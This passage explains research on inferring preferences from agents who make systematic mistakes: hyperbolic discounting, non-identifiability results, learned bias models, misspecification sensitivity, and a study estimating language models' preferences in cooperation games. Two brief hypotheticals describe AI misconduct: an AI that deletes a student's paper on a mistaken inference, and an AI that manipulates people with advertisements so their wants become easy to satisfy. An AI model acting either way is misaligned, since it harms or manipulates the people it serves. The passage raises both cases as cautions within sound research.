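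*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses walks like this to study how to infer preferences from systematic mistakes. The logit rule allows for mistakes but treats them as random. If the dieter gives in every time he passes the shop, an observer using that rule will become increasingly certain that he likes doughnuts best. The dieter may know all the facts and still fail to do what he thinks best. This is a different problem from the observer not knowing his beliefs, as with the bets on rain, or not knowing whether he follows the causal or the evidential rule.

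### Why the doughnut wins at the last moment

Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Psychologists describe this pattern with hyperbolic discounting, in which a utility of u that is d steps away is worth

u / (1 + kd)

now, where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1, a doughnut has a utility of 10 and a meal at the café has a utility of 18. At the start of the walk, the dieter's options are worth:

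Nearer doughnut shop, 6 steps away = 10/7 = 1.43

Doughnut shop on the route, 7 steps away = 10/8 = 1.25

Café, 9 steps away = 18/10 = 1.8

So he heads for the café. When he is one step from the doughnut shop, the café is still three steps away:

Doughnut = 10/2 = 5

Café = 18/4 = 4.5

Now he prefers the doughnut. This couldn't happen with a constant discount factor like the one in Bellman's equation, because each step forward would raise both values by the same proportion.

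Evans and colleagues call this kind of planner naive, because he doesn't foresee that he will change his mind. A sophisticated planner, Beth, has the same utilities and the same impatience, but knows she would give in. A detour that avoids the doughnut shop takes 11 steps, so the café is worth 18/12 = 1.5 to her by that route. The nearer doughnut shop is worth 1.43, so she takes the detour.

If we know the dieter is naive, his lapse narrows down how much he values the café. If a doughnut is worth 10 to him, the café must be worth more than about 14.3, or he would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 20, or he would have walked past the second one. If he had gone straight to the café, we would have learned only that it was worth a lot to him. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives another example, of a walker close to a hole. A rational walker moves away from the hole whatever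 rewards lie beyond it, so the choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so we learn which reward is larger.

### Inferring values and mistakes together

Usually the observer doesn't know what kind of mistake someone is making. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible walkers. Each has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a level of impatience and a level of random error. Each is also naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The program calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed steps, then uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each combination of values, beliefs and biases.

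If the dieter knows what is open and likes both doughnut shops equally, he is probably either naive or very erratic. If we aren't sure what he knows, he may have wanted a doughnut and not known that the nearer shop was open. Similarly, Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have gone there for noodles and settled for the café. How much she likes noodles affects the probability of her walk only if she thought the shop was open.

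Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the ones people make. They first showed 120 people one of the two walks, after two earlier trips on which the walker had taken an efficient route to the café. The participants, who knew that the walker had accurate information, rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, above those about wanting variety or liking long walks.

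Other participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know what the walker believed. Of these, 31 wrote explanations of the dieter's walk and 40 wrote explanations of Beth's. In each case the program and the participants agreed on the three best explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. Temptation is less probable because it accounts for the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, such as 14.3 to 20 in the example above.

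In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker eat doughnuts on two trips and take the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants also thought the walker preferred it. A program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the trip to the café only as an error.

The match is less impressive than it looks. The 54% has a margin of error of seven points either way, so people may have been evenly split. The walkers were also imaginary, like the people choosing candy, so there were no true preferences to check the answers against.

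### Any behaviour fits any values

The program could separate values from mistakes because Evans and colleagues told it which mistakes were possible. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without that information.

They suppose that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer then looks for a decision rule and a reward function that together produce this behaviour. Many pairs do:

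| Decision rule | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Naive planning | 18 for the café, 10 for a doughnut |
| Always take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the dieter actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Always take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the dieter actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Respond to each situation in a fixed way, ignoring rewards | 0 for everything |

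The last decision rule ignores rewards, so it explains the dieter's behaviour equally well when paired with any other reward function. He might love doughnuts, hate them, or care only about something unrelated. An observer therefore can't rule out any values from his behaviour without assuming something about his decision rule. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

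Locking doors could sometimes distinguish the goal-seeker from the restless agent, but it can't distinguish between the four pairs here. The observer already knows what the dieter would do if the doughnut shop were locked, and all four pairs predict it.

The consequences could be serious for someone trying to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem about unreliable reward signals, which implies that whatever the helper does, the helper's regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

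### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One way to make this precise is to measure a theory by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't favour the first row of the table:

1. A decision rule and a reward function that fit the behaviour are also a recipe for producing it, since a computer can apply one to the other. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
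2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few extra lines are enough to write any of the last three pairs. For the maximiser, they say "give 1 to whatever this program does, and choose the action with the highest reward".
3. These three pairs are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits.
4. The intended pair also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how big they are. This takes further information, so it is longer.

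Suppose the odd pairs add 100 bits to the program for the behaviour and the intended pair adds 1,000. A common way of favouring simplicity halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. The intended pair would then start out 2⁹⁰⁰ times less probable than each odd pair, and no observation could change this ratio, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first three steps for any programming language that can briefly express operations such as "choose the highest". They conjecture the fourth, citing as evidence how detailed human mistakes are. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include the size of every such effect and settle cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

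A problem remains even if the fourth step is wrong. Reversing both the decision rule and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. Describing the dieter as wanting the café and planning naively is therefore about as simple as describing him as wanting to avoid it and pursuing the opposite of his goals in the same naive way.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. The fixed responses still do well if we count a program's running time as well as its length. We could require the decision rule and the reward function to be about equally complicated, but an odd pair could still meet this requirement by using fixed responses in some situations and the maximiser in the rest.

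We might be able to tell what someone wants by looking at how their brain makes decisions. Suppose we could read the procedure that Rosa, the poker player, follows. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, she probably wants money. If it estimates her chances from Max's confident play and calls when they are bad, she probably wants him to win. But we would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Max's confidence.

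### Assuming that people are mostly sensible

The natural reply is that people are at least roughly good at getting what they want. This assumption excludes the minimiser and the fixed responses, but not the maximiser in the second row, who wants to do exactly what he does and so never makes a mistake. To exclude him, the observer must also assume limits on what people can value. For example, the observer might assume that the dieter cares about which restaurant he reaches but not about each turn he takes.

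Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They wanted to avoid guessing which bias a person has, because a wrong guess can do harm. In one of their examples, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an AI that assumes the bias is hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student can write it again.

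Their observer used a neural network to learn the decision rule from behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of walker on maps with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Walkers either chose perfectly or were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each of these six types had one version that made random errors and one that didn't. Rewards depended only on the square, and each walker used the same decision rule on every map.

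In one method, the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its decision rule and its estimate of the rewards together. In another, it first trained on 7,000 maps with the walker's rewards given, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. Known goals help because they show how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. The observer can reject the minimiser if the walker heads for the rewards on those maps, and the fixed responses if its behaviour changes when the rewards do.

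Shah and colleagues then planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this achieved:

| How the observer inferred the rewards | Average over all 12 walkers | Walker who chooses perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect choices | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network, assuming the logit rule | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network, learning from known goals | 89.5% | 86.9% |
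| Network, starting from perfect planning and adjusting | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect choices | 71.9% | 98.1% |

With no starting assumption, the network recovered almost nothing about the rewards. Yet it best predicted the walkers' moves on new maps, getting 72% of the perfect walker's moves right, compared with 62% to 64% for the two learning methods. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, since the network predicted the behaviour well using the wrong values.

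Both learning methods beat the fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues think the network's imprecise planning hurts the results more than learning the biases helps. Their figures support this for the six walkers who made no random errors. The exact calculation did better than both learning methods for all six, even though it wrongly treated five of them as unbiased. But it did badly when walkers made random errors, falling below 10% in some cases.

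Real people may also have different biases in different tasks, so a decision rule learned from someone's shopping may not apply to their career. They may get better with practice, too. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that a person is learning to choose well, rather than that they already do. They prove that an observer can recover the person's preferences in some such settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

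### Mistakes that people recognise

People infer each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their argument applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get just from observing behavior and preferring simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. The participants who said the dieter had given in to temptation were probably relying on assumptions like these.

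An AI could learn them from people's judgements, but those judgements are not always consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between lotteries were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. Shared judgements may therefore be enough to reject the minimiser, but not to determine exactly how much the dieter wanted the doughnut.

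Competing explanations of a person's choices matter most when the observer can influence that person. Suppose an AI shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. Their behaviour fits both the theory that they now want the product and the theory that the advertisement made them act against their own interests. An AI that accepted the first theory could appear to satisfy people by making them want things that are easy to provide. Most people would call this manipulation, but an observer couldn't detect it from the purchases alone.

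### When the decision rule is slightly wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to make the assumed decision rule more accurate. Researchers can add known biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or learn the rule from data, as Shah and colleagues did. Neither will give a perfect model of a person. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the rule leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

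The difference between two reward functions is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the two rank every possible way of behaving in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is wrong about the discount factor, however slightly, the error in the rewards is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The corridor illustrates why. For an agent in the middle, going forward is worth (1 − γ)g + d more than waiting a step, where g is what it gains in the goal room and d is what it loses by standing still. Suppose γ is 0.9, g is 100 and d is −0.5, so the agent slightly enjoys standing still. Its preference for going forward is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. An observer who knows g but thinks γ is 0.91 will solve 9 + d = 9.5, get d = 0.5, and conclude that the agent dislikes standing still. The error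 in d is 0.01 × g, so the larger the distant reward, the more it distorts the estimate of a small immediate one.

There is also no such guarantee if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead from one situation to another. Small errors in measuring behaviour can be even worse. Someone who follows the logit rule and values A at 0.02 more than B chooses A 50.5% of the time, while someone with an equally strong preference for B chooses A 49.5% of the time. An observer whose estimate is off by one percentage point could get the preference backwards.

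Under the logit rule, an observer who misjudges how random the choices are multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same positive number, which doesn't affect their order.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who could exclude unlikely reward functions might do better. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the exact calculation treated a naive walker as near-perfect and still achieved 96% of the possible reward.

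Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They identify conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these conditions, that a single reward function fits the data best, rarely holds. They also object to measuring the error by the numerical distance between reward functions, because two reward functions with very small values can be close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

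### Language models that share and compete

Researchers can also try to infer what an AI system values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated the preferences and the decision errors of three language models together: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each model played three games with a partner for one to five rounds:

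- In a public goods game, players could give up tokens to increase the total that both received.
- In a collective-risk game, both players might lose some of the tokens they kept if their joint contributions were too low.
- In a common-pool game, both players drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

Choices also affected an environmental score, which was separate from the tokens. Abels and colleagues assumed that each model cared about its own tokens, its partner's tokens, the gap between them and the environment, and they estimated a weight for each. They allowed for five kinds of departure from perfect choice: discounting the future, looking only one round ahead, choosing inconsistently between good and bad options, tending to repeat or avoid the last action, and sometimes choosing completely at random. The last of these, with probability ε, and looking only one round ahead, with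 probability ω, enter the formula directly:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(action | full planning) + ω × P(action | one-round planning)] + ε / (number of actions)

The public goods game shows why they estimated both together. Suppose that each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and gives 0.7 to the partner, so the player takes a net loss of 0.4. In a single round, a player who cares only about tokens should contribute if it puts more than 0.4/1.1, or about 36%, of its weight on the partner's tokens. But if the partner copies the player's last move, a token contributed now brings back 0.7 in the next round. A completely selfish player who plans ahead would then contribute, while a fairly generous one who considers only the current round might not.

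Without instructions about what to value, the models seemed much more selfish in the games than in a separate set of 15 tests based on one-off choices. In the tests, they put about as much weight on their partner's tokens as on their own, and a lot of weight on the environment. In the games, they put almost no weight on their partner's tokens, and usually less on the environment than in the tests. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sighted planning can't fully explain it.

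Abels and colleagues also told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions. The inferred weights broadly followed these instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but the exact weights were less reliable. For models told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the common-pool game. The models may not have followed the instruction in the common-pool game, or the estimates may have left out something about how they chose.

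Estimating the models' preferences and errors together predicted their new choices better than assuming they planned perfectly. It also did better than assuming they valued exactly what their instructions said, even when that assumption was combined with an adjustment for errors. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming perfect planning with the instructed values.

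But good predictions don't show that the split between values and errors is correct, and Abels and colleagues say their method doesn't establish a unique split. The method avoids the reversed explanation by assuming that the weights on tokens and on the environment can't be negative, and that a model can't systematically prefer actions it values less. It also starts by assuming that full planning and consistent choice are more likely than large errors.

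The partners were programs that followed fixed rules, such as copying the model's last move or always contributing the same amount. Each model was told its partner's rule, and the calculations assumed that it used this information. If a model didn't know the rule, the observer would also have to estimate what it expected its partner to do. Otherwise, a model that kept its tokens because it expected its partner to contribute nothing could look purely selfish.
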